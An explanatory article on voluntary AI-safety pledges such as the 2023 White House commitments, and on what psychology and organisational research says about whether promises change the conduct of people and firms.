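# Voluntary pledges by AI developers to choose beneficial designs: how they work, when to believe them, and how they compare with pledges in other industries

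## What is a pledge to choose beneficial designs?

A voluntary pledge, also called a voluntary commitment, is a public promise about future conduct that no law required at the time. AI developers, the companies and researchers who build systems such as chatbots and image generators, have made many such pledges since the late 2010s. Some have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and others have promised to mark AI-generated images so that viewers can recognise them.

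A beneficial design is a design choice that a developer makes for the good of society and not only for capability or profit. People ask developers to promise such choices because a safer design can exist and still go unused. For example, the developer of an image generator could remove abusive pictures from the training data, the examples from which the system learns, but someone has to find those pictures, and the process may remove useful ones too. The developer could also build in a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies an image as AI-generated, though some customers would prefer a product without one. These choices take money or time or reduce capability, and much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

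Seth Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, separated the technical challenge of developing beneficial designs from the social challenge of getting developers to use them. Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, judged that the field mostly built more capable AI with little regard to its effects on society. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, defended the call for beneficial AI by pointing to the field's traditional focus, though he granted that the call might seem odd because nobody in their right mind would want the opposite. Intellectual interest, as well as money, can draw developers away from beneficial designs. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described an "intellectualist" faction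 that wants to develop AI for intellectual reasons. A researcher of that kind might pass over a dull, safe design even if it cost little.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

Baum's 2017 paper divides the ways of changing developers' choices into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures act on developers from outside, such as a law that forbids a design or a subsidy that rewards one. Their premise is that developers do not want the beneficial design, so they generally need a way to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures make developers want the beneficial design. Baum's examples are social norms within AI communities, respected messengers, framings that make beneficial AI more appealing, and stigma against AI that is not beneficial.

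The two groups of measures interact, because people react to rules. Baum notes that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Some people believe that a ban on flag burning would lead to more flag burning, because people would do it to protest the ban. Baum concludes that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones. The support for this comes largely from analogy with fields such as environmental protection, since there was little research on promoting beneficial AI.

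Pledges can fall on either side of this division. If a researcher signs a pledge because she believes in it, and signing makes her more determined to act on it, the pledge works as an intrinsic measure. But a company that signs and then fears criticism for breaking its word has created outside pressure on itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that an actor may deliberately give itself an incentive to act in a certain way "as a commitment mechanism". Outside pressure can also exist before a company signs. The White House announcement *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises of a second group of signers as steps to take while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". "Voluntary" therefore means only that no law compelled the promise,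 and a firm may still have signed because it expected a law.

The motive behind a pledge may affect how long it lasts. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) applies research on motivation to AI developers. It defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for some separate outcome. It cites evidence that intrinsic motivation predicts greater persistence and better performance. It also draws on self-determination theory, which holds that intrinsic motivation grows when an activity gives people more competence, autonomy or connection to others. If the theory carries over to pledges, a promise that engineers chose freely should hold up better than one their employer signed under pressure. But a company has no psychological need for autonomy, so the argument can apply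 at most to the staff behind a company's pledge.

### Promises about design and promises about procedure

A design pledge commits a developer to some property of the system itself. Examples are promises to mark AI-generated content, to keep sexual-abuse imagery out of training data, and not to build autonomous weapons. A procedural pledge commits the developer to steps such as testing the system, reporting on it or letting auditors in. A developer can keep a procedural pledge without changing the product. For example, it can test a model, find that the model gives real help with cyberattacks, publish the finding and release the model anyway.

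Most AI pledges are procedural. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 into 30 checkable items. By a rough count, 19 of these concern testing, sharing information, guarding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing reports. Four concern watermarks and other marks of origin, though one of those is about working with other firms and standards bodies. The other seven are mostly about research, education and broad aims such as protecting children, which may or may not affect a design.

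The imbalance probably has several causes. A company can promise to look for a danger before anyone knows the remedy, but to promise a safer design it needs some idea of which design is safer. A common text also has to suit firms with different products. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, is relevant to nearly all of them, but a promise to watermark images is irrelevant to a firm that doesn't generate any. Procedural promises can also fit some firms poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitment to protect model weights also covered companies that largely do not develop models. Finally, a procedural promise restricts a company less, because the company keeps control over what it builds and sells. Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, partly combine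 the two kinds of promise, since a developer may respond to a bad test result by changing the design.

### The parts of a pledge

To judge a pledge, a reader needs to know who promises what to whom, by when, on what evidence, and with what way out. Pledges often omit some of these details. The table below breaks down one sentence from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) about bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report faults.

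| Part | Wording in the sentence |
|---|---|
| Who promises | "They", meaning the companies that make the commitment |
| To whom | Not stated |
| What exactly | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses", or adding AI systems to "existing bug bounty programs" |
| For which systems | "systems within scope" |
| By when | Not stated |
| On what evidence | Not stated |
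| With what way out | Not stated, apart from the limit on scope |

The rest of the document fills some of these gaps, and the scope matters most. Wang and colleagues report that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the named examples. Under a literal reading, a company whose next model fell slightly short of GPT-4 had no obligations for that model. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording so that the commitments covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

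The White House announced that the companies would undertake the commitments "immediately", which gives a start date but no deadline for setting up a bounty programme. The end point is clearer, because the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments are weakest on evidence, since only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything about their conduct. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report, which PBS ran as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

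The word "or" in the bounty sentence also matters, because it lets a company comply by either of two routes. A company with an existing programme could comply by extending it to AI. Wang and colleagues scored the two routes as separate items, each worth a point, so a company that took only one would seem to have done half of what it promised, although the sentence asks for no more.

### Who makes the promise

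A personal pledge binds an individual, whoever their employer is. In July 2018, for example, AI researchers signed a promise to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Signing an open letter only expresses a view about what should happen, so someone who signs one and then does nothing has not broken a promise about their own conduct. The Future of Life Institute, in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*, counted thousands of AI researchers behind two such letters, one for beneficial AI and one against offensive autonomous weapons.

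A company pledge comes from one firm, as when Google published principles in June 2018 that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In a joint pledge, several firms make the same promise. In April 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others adopted principles from the child-safety organisation Thorn that included keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data. In a government-brokered pledge, a state asks for the promise and often helps write it, as the White House did with seven companies in July 2023. A brokered pledge is usually also a joint one, but the distinction matters because only a government can threaten a law if firms refuse.

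### Three tests, and the selection effect

Saying that a pledge "worked" can mean that it was kept, that it caused the conduct, or that the conduct did some good, and these three claims are easy to confuse.

Outsiders can judge whether a developer kept a pledge only from what they can see. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for an item only if they found public documents from the company that showed compliance. A zero could mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. A low score is therefore stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of a broken promise.

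It is harder to tell whether a pledge caused a developer's behavior, because that requires a comparison with what the developer would have done without the pledge. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do this kind of testing. The phrase "existing bug bounty programs" also suggests that some of the promised work had already begun. A company can keep such a promise without changing anything it does. A pledge can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it. If a firm promises to test every model but tests only six in ten, the pledge still did a good deal if the firm would otherwise have tested none.

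A pledge can change a developer's design without having much effect on the world. For example, a developer might add a watermark only because it pledged to, but anyone who wanted to deceive people might remove it in seconds. A pledge can also do harm even if the developer keeps it. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. That illusion could weaken the case for a law that would have achieved more.

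The most common mistake about causation is to compare firms that signed a pledge with firms that did not, and to credit the pledge with the difference. The firms may have differed before anyone signed, which is called a selection effect. Suppose there are 100 developers, 50 careful and 50 careless, and that 90% of the careful developers and 20% of the careless ones test their models before release. A pledge to test is then introduced. It changes nobody's conduct, but it appeals more to careful developers, so 40 of them sign, along with 10 of the careless ones.

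| | Careful firms that test | Careless firms that test | Share that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 signers | 36 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 38 of 50, or 76% |
| 50 non-signers | 9 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 17 of 50, or 34% |

Signers test more than twice as often as non-signers, a gap of 42 percentage points, and the pledge produced none of it.

Something like this may explain a pattern in the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signers tended to score higher than later ones, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tended to score higher than non-members. The gap between earlier and later signers may be because the early signers had longer to act on their promises, or because the companies already doing the most were the readiest to sign. It is impossible to tell which from the scores, since all 16 companies in the study had signed and the study contains no earlier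 scores for them.

Measurements from before and after the signing would help. In the example, suppose that a year later 84% of signers and 38% of non-signers test their models. The gap is now 46 points, but signers have risen by 8 points and non-signers by 4. If both groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, the pledge accounts for only 4 points. That assumption may be wrong. The estimate is too high if companies signed because they had already decided to test more, and too low if non-signers started testing because their rivals promised to.

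## Does making a promise change what a person does?

Psychologists can avoid the selection effect by deciding at random whom to ask for a promise. If the people they ask then behave differently from the people they don't, the request caused the difference. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, mostly on students and householders, and usually conclude that promising to do something makes a person more likely to do it. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) take the same view in *Commitment consistency*, giving the example of a person who pledges part of each month's income to charity and is then more likely to donate. This tendency to act in line with what one has earlier said or done is called the consistency effect.

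Some promises change behavior, usually by a modest amount. But when researchers repeated several of the best-known experiments on promises, they did not get the original results, and some promises may lead people to do less.

### Why a promise might bind the person who makes it

The American psychologist Leon Festinger gave the best-known explanation in 1957. In his theory, cognitive dissonance is an unpleasant state that arises when a person holds two conflicting thoughts, and the person wants to be rid of it. Suppose an engineer has signed a promise to test every model for dangerous abilities, but a deadline tempts her to skip a test. The thought "I promised to test" conflicts with "I am skipping the test". She can resolve the conflict by running the test, in which case the promise has changed what she does.

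But she may instead resolve the clash by deciding that the test was never important, that her manager made the decision, or that the promise covers only larger models. Festinger's theory predicts that she will try to resolve it, but not how. In the 1960s Elliot Aronson, who had studied under Festinger, made the prediction more specific. He argued that dissonance is strongest when people act against their idea of themselves, for example as honest and competent. On that view, the promise will influence an engineer most if she thinks of herself as someone who keeps her word.

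Festinger and James Carlsmith reported the classic experiment in 1959. They had male students do an hour of deliberately dull work, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated the work on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not been asked to tell anyone anything, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 resolved the conflict between their opinion and what they had said by coming to believe what they had said.

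In the 1960s, Daryl Bem offered a simpler account, called self-perception, in which people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, as an outsider would. On this account, an engineer who sees her name under a safety pledge concludes that she is the sort of person who cares about safety, and she makes later choices to match. Self-perception requires no discomfort, so it could affect even an engineer who agreed with the pledge from the start and never felt torn, whereas dissonance can only affect one who is breaking her word or thinking of breaking it.

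Robert Cialdini, the psychologist who wrote *Influence*, said that a commitment changes people most when it is active, public, effortful and freely chosen. Each condition makes the promise harder to explain away. An engineer who wrote her own promise cannot tell herself that she merely failed to object. If others heard it, they can remind her. If it took effort, she cannot easily dismiss it as a whim, and if nobody made her promise, she can attribute the decision only to herself.

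Delia Cioffi and Randy Garner tested the "active" condition in 1996 by asking students to volunteer for an AIDS education project. Some students had to fill in a form to say yes, and others said yes by leaving a form blank. Of those who filled in the form, 49% turned up, compared with 17% of those who left it blank. Researchers whose employer signs a pledge on behalf of all its staff are more like the students who left the form blank.

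### Small requests followed by large ones

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. In their first experiment, they phoned 156 women in Palo Alto, California. They asked some of the women a few questions about household soaps. They asked others whether they would answer such questions, without then asking them. A third group only heard a description of the organisation. Three days later, the caller asked these women, and a fourth group he had not called before, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every household product.

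Of the women the caller had first asked to answer the questions, 52.8% agreed to the visit, compared with 33.3% of those he had only asked to say they would answer, 27.8% of those who had heard the description, and 22% of those he had not called before. The women who said they would answer, and then had nothing to do, are the closest match to people who sign a pledge. They agreed to the visit 11 percentage points more often than the women with no earlier call, but with fewer than 40 women in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that size. Most of the effect appeared only when the women had also answered the questions.

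In the second and more famous experiment, with 112 people, Freedman and Fraser asked some residents to put a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window, and others to display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign or sign a petition on either subject. Two weeks later, different researchers asked these residents, and some who had received no earlier request, to have a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for a week or more. Fewer than 20% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign. In the other three groups combined, 47% agreed, although two of those groups had not previously been asked about road safety. This fits Bem's account well, since people who had signed a petition about beauty may have begun to see themselves as public-spirited and acted accordingly on a different question.

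These figures rightly cover everyone who received the small request, including people who refused it, though Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on a blog for psychology teachers, treats this as a drawback. In the telephone experiment, about a third of the women refused the small request, and none of them later agreed to the large one. So nearly 80% of the women who agreed to answer the questions later accepted the visit. Comparing that figure with the 22% among women who had no earlier call would bring back the selection effect that random assignment had removed, because the 22% group still included women who would have refused the small request.

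Later experiments gave weaker results. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in 1983 and found that the average effect was small and that nearly half the studies showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

### Preaching and then remembering one's own failures

Most people who sign a pledge for beneficial AI already agree with it, so experiments like Festinger's, in which people argue against their own opinions, are a poor match for their situation. Around 1990 Aronson and his students developed the hypocrisy method for goals that people support but don't always live up to. A person first urges others to do the right thing and then recalls times they did not do it themselves.

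*Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) describes two earlier experiments on condom use. In the first, students wrote speeches in favour of condoms. Some then recorded the speech on video, believing that high-school pupils would watch it, and some also thought about times when they had not used condoms. Those who did both expressed the strongest intention to change. In the follow-up, students could buy cheap condoms, and 83% of those who had done both bought some, a significantly larger share than in any other group.

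Buying a product is still a step away from using it, and researchers cannot observe what people do in the bedroom. Dickerson and colleagues studied a behavior they could observe, which was showering. During a drought in California, when the university at Santa Cruz was asking everyone to save water, a researcher posing as a member of the campus water office stopped 80 women on their way from the pool to the showers. She asked some of them questions that brought out how they sometimes wasted water. She had others print their names on a flyer that told people to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. A colleague in the open shower room then secretly timed each woman's shower. She had gone ahead before the treatment began, so she did not know which one the woman had received.

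| What the swimmers did | Average time the water ran | Turned the water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions and signed the flyer | 220.5 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Only answered the questions | 248.3 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Only signed the flyer | 241.1 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Neither | 301.8 seconds | 7 of 20 |

The women who had signed and remembered used the shower for 81 seconds less than those who had done neither, a cut of 27%. Textbooks report this result, but the women who had done both did not differ significantly from those who had done only one, and a test across all four groups found no significant effect. Individual times varied too much for groups of 20 women to settle the question. Dickerson and colleagues also concede that they cannot fully rule out that the treatment simply reminded the women to save water.

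The women who only signed the flyer were twice as likely as the untreated women to turn the water off while soaping, but their showers were not significantly shorter. Signing a pledge may have more effect on a clear act that a person can point to, such as turning off a tap, than on total water use, which depends on many small decisions that nobody sees.

Jeff Stone and Nicholas Fernandez reviewed the hypocrisy experiments in *To Practice What We Preach* (2008). They concluded that people change most when they publicly speak up for a behavior and are then privately reminded of their own recent failures to do it. Privacy probably matters because people who are exposed in public have a reason to defend themselves. In 1997, Stone and other colleagues had also found that people may relieve the feeling of hypocrisy by doing some other good deed. Most gave to a charity when that was their only option,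 but most bought condoms when they could do either. So the method depends on people being able to do the right act easily while they feel the discomfort. A signing ceremony includes the public statement but usually lacks the private reminder.

### Promises to save energy and water

Researchers have most often tested promises about environmental habits, because a meter can show whether people kept their promises. Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Michael Pallak in the 1970s in which households that made a public commitment used less energy for six months or more. In *Can Commitment Change Behavior?*, Katzev and Wang (1994) reviewed laboratory and field studies and concluded that it can, especially in saving resources.

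Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) were more guarded in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, calling the results mixed. Their meta-analysis, which statistically pooled separate studies, found that people who made commitments changed their behavior in both the short and the long term. The advantage was clearest when they were compared with groups that received no treatment. But people who make a promise also get a visit, some information and a reason to think about the subject, and any of these might help without the promise.

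Katie Baca-Motes and colleagues (2012) came closer to measuring the effect of the promise alone. At a hotel in California, some guests promised at check-in to reuse their towels and received a "Friend of the Earth" lapel pin. They were over 25% more likely than other guests to hang up at least one towel for reuse. Nobody had threatened to check on them. The promise was easy to keep because it named one act, which the guest could do within a day and with almost no effort.

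### The failed replication of a classic method

Dissonance theory lost much of its experimental support in 2024, when Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the method behind most of its evidence in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. In this method, called induced compliance, people argue for something they oppose, and researchers check whether their opinions change. The theory predicts that opinions will change most when people feel free to refuse, because they then have no outside excuse for what they argued. The study the team modeled its replication on had reported a very large effect of this kind, but with only 30 participants.

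The new experiment involved 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Two groups argued against their own view, most of them by writing in favour of higher tuition fees. One of these groups was told that writing was completely voluntary and signed a form saying so, while the other was simply told to write. A third group wrote about other university policies. All the students then rated the fee increase from 1 to 9.

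The reminder of freedom made students feel much freer to decline, as intended, but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Students who received it rated the increase at 2.60 on average, compared with 2.66 for those who received an instruction. The effect size *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers, was −0.03. A *d* of 0.2 is considered small, and the original study reported a *d* of 2.40.

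Students who had argued for higher fees did like the idea slightly more than those who had written about a neutral topic, whose average was 2.14 (*d* = 0.26). Vaidis and colleagues discuss several explanations. Inconsistency alone might produce dissonance, whether or not people feel free. Or the students may have persuaded themselves while thinking up reasons, which requires no dissonance. The students who argued for higher fees also reported more inner conflict than those with the neutral topic. But among those who had argued freely, the students who felt the most conflict liked the increase least, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort drove the change.

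In *When replication fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) added that much of the older research on dissonance had used too few participants, and concluded that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability. Others may still defend some form of the theory. The replication measured opinions, not conduct, and its participants argued against their own views, so it does not refute the shower or hotel studies. It does weaken the case for Cialdini's "freely chosen" condition. It also gives some support to the idea that producing arguments changes people more than reminding them that they are free to choose, which would favour pledges that ask signers to write down their reasons.

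### Signing at the top of the form

A second famous finding, about signatures, was discredited for worse reasons. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly when they sign a declaration of honesty at the top, before entering any figures, than when they sign at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and a field study of more than 13,000 car-insurance policies, in which customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles. The idea appealed to governments and insurers because moving a signature line is free.

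In 2020 the same researchers and two others published six further experiments in which they found no benefit. One was a direct repeat, with over 1,200 people, of an original laboratory experiment. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data could not be genuine. For example, the mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, with none higher, a pattern that real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the original paper that September. In 2023 the same blog reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

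This leaves no good evidence that the position of a signature matters. Signing may still help, but the main comparison could not test that because everyone in it signed. To test whether a promise of honesty helps, researchers have to compare people who make one with people who do not.

### Honesty oaths and the importance of wording

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, made that comparison with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. They asked 44 researchers to propose, evaluate and select oaths that people could take before they had a chance to cheat, and ended up with 21. Each participant took one of these oaths or none, and played an online game about paying tax in which cheating could earn them real money. The groups averaged nearly a thousand people each.

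Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven did not. All were promises of honesty, made in the same game by the same sort of people, so the differences in their effects came from their content and from chance. The Prague University of Economics and Business notes in its *Management summary* of the study that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably pick the most effective oaths, although the experts did somewhat better. Someone who drafts a pledge for AI researchers will therefore probably misjudge the wording unless they test it.

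This experiment is the strongest single piece of evidence that a promise can change conduct, because it was large, included people who promised nothing, and measured what people did with money at stake. But its conditions were easier than those professional oaths face in working life. The participants acted almost immediately after taking the oath, they had no colleagues or employer to answer to, and the sums were small.

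Loyalty to colleagues can work against a pledge. *Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments on commitment and cheating, reports that people who commit to a norm, for example by signing an oath, become slightly more honest, while people who feel committed to other individuals become slightly less honest. An engineer who has pledged to report test results and also feels loyal to a team that wants to ship its product would be subject to both effects.

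### When a promise takes the place of the act

Some researchers have found that declaring a good intention can reduce later effort. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) had law students write down an intention to make good use of their studies. The experimenter read and acknowledged some students' intentions, while nobody seemed to notice the others'. The students then had up to 45 minutes to work on legal cases and could stop when they liked. Among students strongly committed to becoming lawyers, those whose intention had been acknowledged stopped sooner.

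Gollwitzer and colleagues explain this through identity. A student studies hard partly in order to be a lawyer, and when someone acknowledges her intention to study, she already feels a little more like one, which is some of what the work was meant to give her. A researcher who wants to be known as responsible might get the same satisfaction from being praised for signing a pledge. The experiments were small and concerned intentions tied to an identity, so they do not show that every public promise backfires. But the results are hard to reconcile with Cialdini's advice to make commitments public. An audience may help when it will later check for a particular act, as with a household's energy use, and hurt when it gives full credit for the announcement.

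Moral licensing is the related idea that someone who has done a good deed, or merely shown good intentions, may feel free to behave less well afterwards. In a 2006 experiment by Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar, people who had only imagined volunteering for community service were then more likely to choose a luxury over a practical product. If pledges work the same way, a developer who has promised to watermark images might feel entitled to be less careful about training data.

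The size of this effect is in dispute. Irene Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 studies with over 7,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31. But journals are more likely to publish striking results, which inflates such averages. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways. One correction reduced the effect to 0.18, and the other reduced it to −0.05, effectively zero. Amanda Rotella and colleagues later pooled more than 100 experiments and again found a small average effect, about 0.18. The effect was much larger, about 0.6, when someone had observed the person's first good deed. If that difference holds up, it is a problem for public pledges, because they are meant to be observed.

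Licensing and the consistency effect predict opposite conduct from the same starting point, and no theory yet reliably predicts which will occur in a given case. The better-tested experiments on explicit promises, such as those on oaths and towels, mostly support the consistency effect. In the typical licensing experiment, people promise nothing about their later conduct, so they can ease off without breaking their word.

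### Why payment or pressure may undo the effect

A company might try to strengthen a pledge by rewarding the staff who sign it. Edward Deci's 1971 experiments are the usual reason given for caution. In one, 24 students solved block puzzles over three sessions, and in the second session Deci paid half of them a dollar per solved puzzle. He left the room for eight minutes in every session, while an observer recorded how long each student kept working on the puzzle when they could also read magazines or do nothing.

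The students whom Deci paid spent 248 seconds on the puzzle in the session before they were paid, 314 seconds in the paid session, and 198 seconds in the session after it. The unpaid students spent 214, 206 and 242 seconds in the same sessions. Payment seemed to have replaced some of the paid students' original interest, so their effort fell below its starting level when the pay stopped. With 12 students in each group, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that tangible rewards that people expect tend to reduce later interest, and that praise tends to raise it. Self-determination theory, which emphasizes autonomy, grew out of this work.

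Applied to a pledge, the argument is that an engineer who signs without reward or threat can explain her signature only by her belief in the promise. If she signs for a bonus, or because her manager is collecting signatures, she has another explanation. She may keep the promise while the bonus or the manager is there, but afterward she has less reason to continue than a colleague who signed unprompted, and possibly less than she had before anyone offered her anything.

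Pressure can also make people defiant. In an earlier shower-room study that Dickerson and colleagues describe, prominent signs told bathers to take shorter showers. Some did, but others sabotaged the signs and took very long showers.

In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students with no real choice changed their minds as much as the free ones, which complicates the argument. But Vaidis and colleagues measured an opinion minutes after the task, while Deci measured whether people carried on once the reason for doing so had gone. Deci's outcome is closer to what matters for a pledge, which has to last for years. His students, however, were playing with a puzzle they enjoyed. Much safety testing is tedious, so people have little interest in it for a reward to reduce. A firm that pays people well to do it and checks the results may get more testing than one that relies on their convictions.

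### A vague statement and a specific promise

One AI researcher signs the sentence "I am committed to developing AI responsibly". Another promises not to approve the release of any model until outside testers have tried to get help with cyberattacks from it, and to put their report on file.

On the dissonance account, the second promise should change behaviour more. If the researcher who made it approves a release without the report, she knows that she has broken her word, and so does anyone who looks for the report. The researcher who promised responsibility can approve the same release and feel no conflict, because he can tell himself that he weighed the risks responsibly. Dickerson and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Leonard Bickman which shows that people can approve of an action in general and still not take it. Of the 500 people Bickman interviewed, 94% expressed favourable attitudes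 towards picking up litter, but only 2% picked up the litter that he had left for them outside.

Experiments on planning support the same conclusion. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans that include a situation and a response, such as "if it is Monday at eight, I will go for a run". People with such plans achieved their goals considerably more often than people who had only the goal (*d* = 0.65). The plan helps because the situation brings the act to mind. "Before I approve a release, I check for the report" is a plan of this kind, unlike "I will be responsible", which includes neither a situation nor a specific response. Such a vague statement is also mostly a claim about what kind of person one is, and Gollwitzer's law students seemed to find making that kind of claim satisfying in itself.

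Vague promises can have an advantage over specific ones. The Californians who signed a petition about beauty became more willing to help with road safety, so a general commitment may affect behavior in situations that its drafters did not foresee. A specific promise can leave its maker free to ignore everything it omits. The researcher with the report on file has kept her word even if the report is alarming and she approves the release anyway. Better wording could solve part of this problem, for instance by adding what she will do if the testers succeed.

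The claims here about AI researchers are inferred from studies of people who took showers, reused towels or played tax games. No known experiment has randomly assigned AI developers to sign or not sign a pledge and then observed their work. The inference is weakest where researchers lack control. A swimmer can turn off a shower by herself, but a researcher who wants to delay a release needs the agreement of colleagues and managers who may have made no promise. The time between promise and action is also longer for AI researchers, at months or years instead of minutes.

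A laboratory could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It could ask a random half of its engineers to promise to do a particular check before each training run, ask the rest for no promise, and count the checks in its logs six months later. It could also give some engineers a vague statement to sign and send others a private reminder of checks they had missed. Because the engineers would talk to one another, the laboratory would do better to assign whole teams than individuals. It would need many teams to detect an effect as small as the one Zickfeld and colleagues found.

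## Can the promises of individuals change what a company builds?

An engineer who keeps every promise about her own work may still see her employer release an untested model. A company cannot feel discomfort about breaking a promise, so the consistency effect cannot work on it directly. A promise changes what a company builds only if people inside it have a reason to act on the promise and enough power to make others listen.

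Employees can quote the promise to a manager who is about to break it. "We said we would test this" is a stronger argument than "I think we should test this", because the manager cannot dismiss it as one engineer's opinion. A promise also affects who applies to work at the company. People who joined because of it have more reason to protest when the company drops it, and a manager takes a greater risk by ignoring them when there are many of them.

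A company may also write the promise into its internal rules and hire someone, such as a head of safety testing, to carry it out. That person's budget and career then depend on the promise, which gives them a reason to defend it when others have forgotten it. A chief executive who made the promise personally could damage their reputation by breaking it. The experiments on individuals apply best to leaders like this, who can act on a promise without asking anyone's permission.

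### Promises that stay on paper

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that adopt a policy because outsiders expect one, but don't change their daily work. Researchers call this decoupling. An AI developer could publish a policy on testing and then give its testers only two days with each model. Outsiders would see the policy but probably never learn how little time the testers had.

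Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, need not involve deceit. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. For example, an AI developer's head office might promise watermarks in good faith while a product team that never heard of the promise ships an image generator without them.

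Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a different gap has become more common and does more damage. In what they call means–ends decoupling, an organisation does carry out its policy, but the policy has little to do with the goal. They expect this where it is hard to tell whether activities serve their purpose. In such fields, they argue, organisations build ever more complex internal structures, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals.

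A developer that promised to hire people to test its AI models for dangerous abilities could easily keep that promise, add a review board and revise the procedure every year without anyone knowing whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. The head of safety testing would then be defending a procedure that might not work, perhaps against engineers with a better idea.

### Talk that draws a firm into action

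The communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen use the term "aspirational talk" for what a company says about the better organisation it hopes to become. They argue that such talk can lead the company to improve even when it is not yet true, because employees and critics start to measure the company against it. On this view, requiring companies to describe only what they have already achieved would remove one of the pressures on them to improve.

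Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, looked for this process among banks that had adopted the Equator Principles. These are voluntary standards for judging the social and environmental risks of large projects, such as dams and mines, before financing them. Ten banks launched the principles in 2003, after campaigners had criticized several of them for the projects they financed, and by September 2011 there were 70 adopters. Signing was easy, and one campaigner said a press release was enough.

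Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and others, and coded more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years, the banks mostly talked about how many banks had signed and why signing was good business. Campaigners replied that signers were evading the principles, and some bankers confirmed this in confidence. For example, a bank could place a project in a lower risk category or relabel the loan as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles did not cover. From about 2007, the banks talked more about carrying out the principles and took up their critics' demands for training, reporting and enforcement. Haack and colleagues call this "moral entrapment", meaning that the banks had claimed the values in public and so found it hard to reject demands to live up to them.

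Several interviewees described the principles as a Trojan horse. To apply them, banks had to hire sustainability specialists, who then pushed for changes in other parts of the business, sometimes with help from outside campaigners. Some banks had refused to sign because, they said, the principles "may get out of control". This suggests they thought signing could change how a bank behaved.

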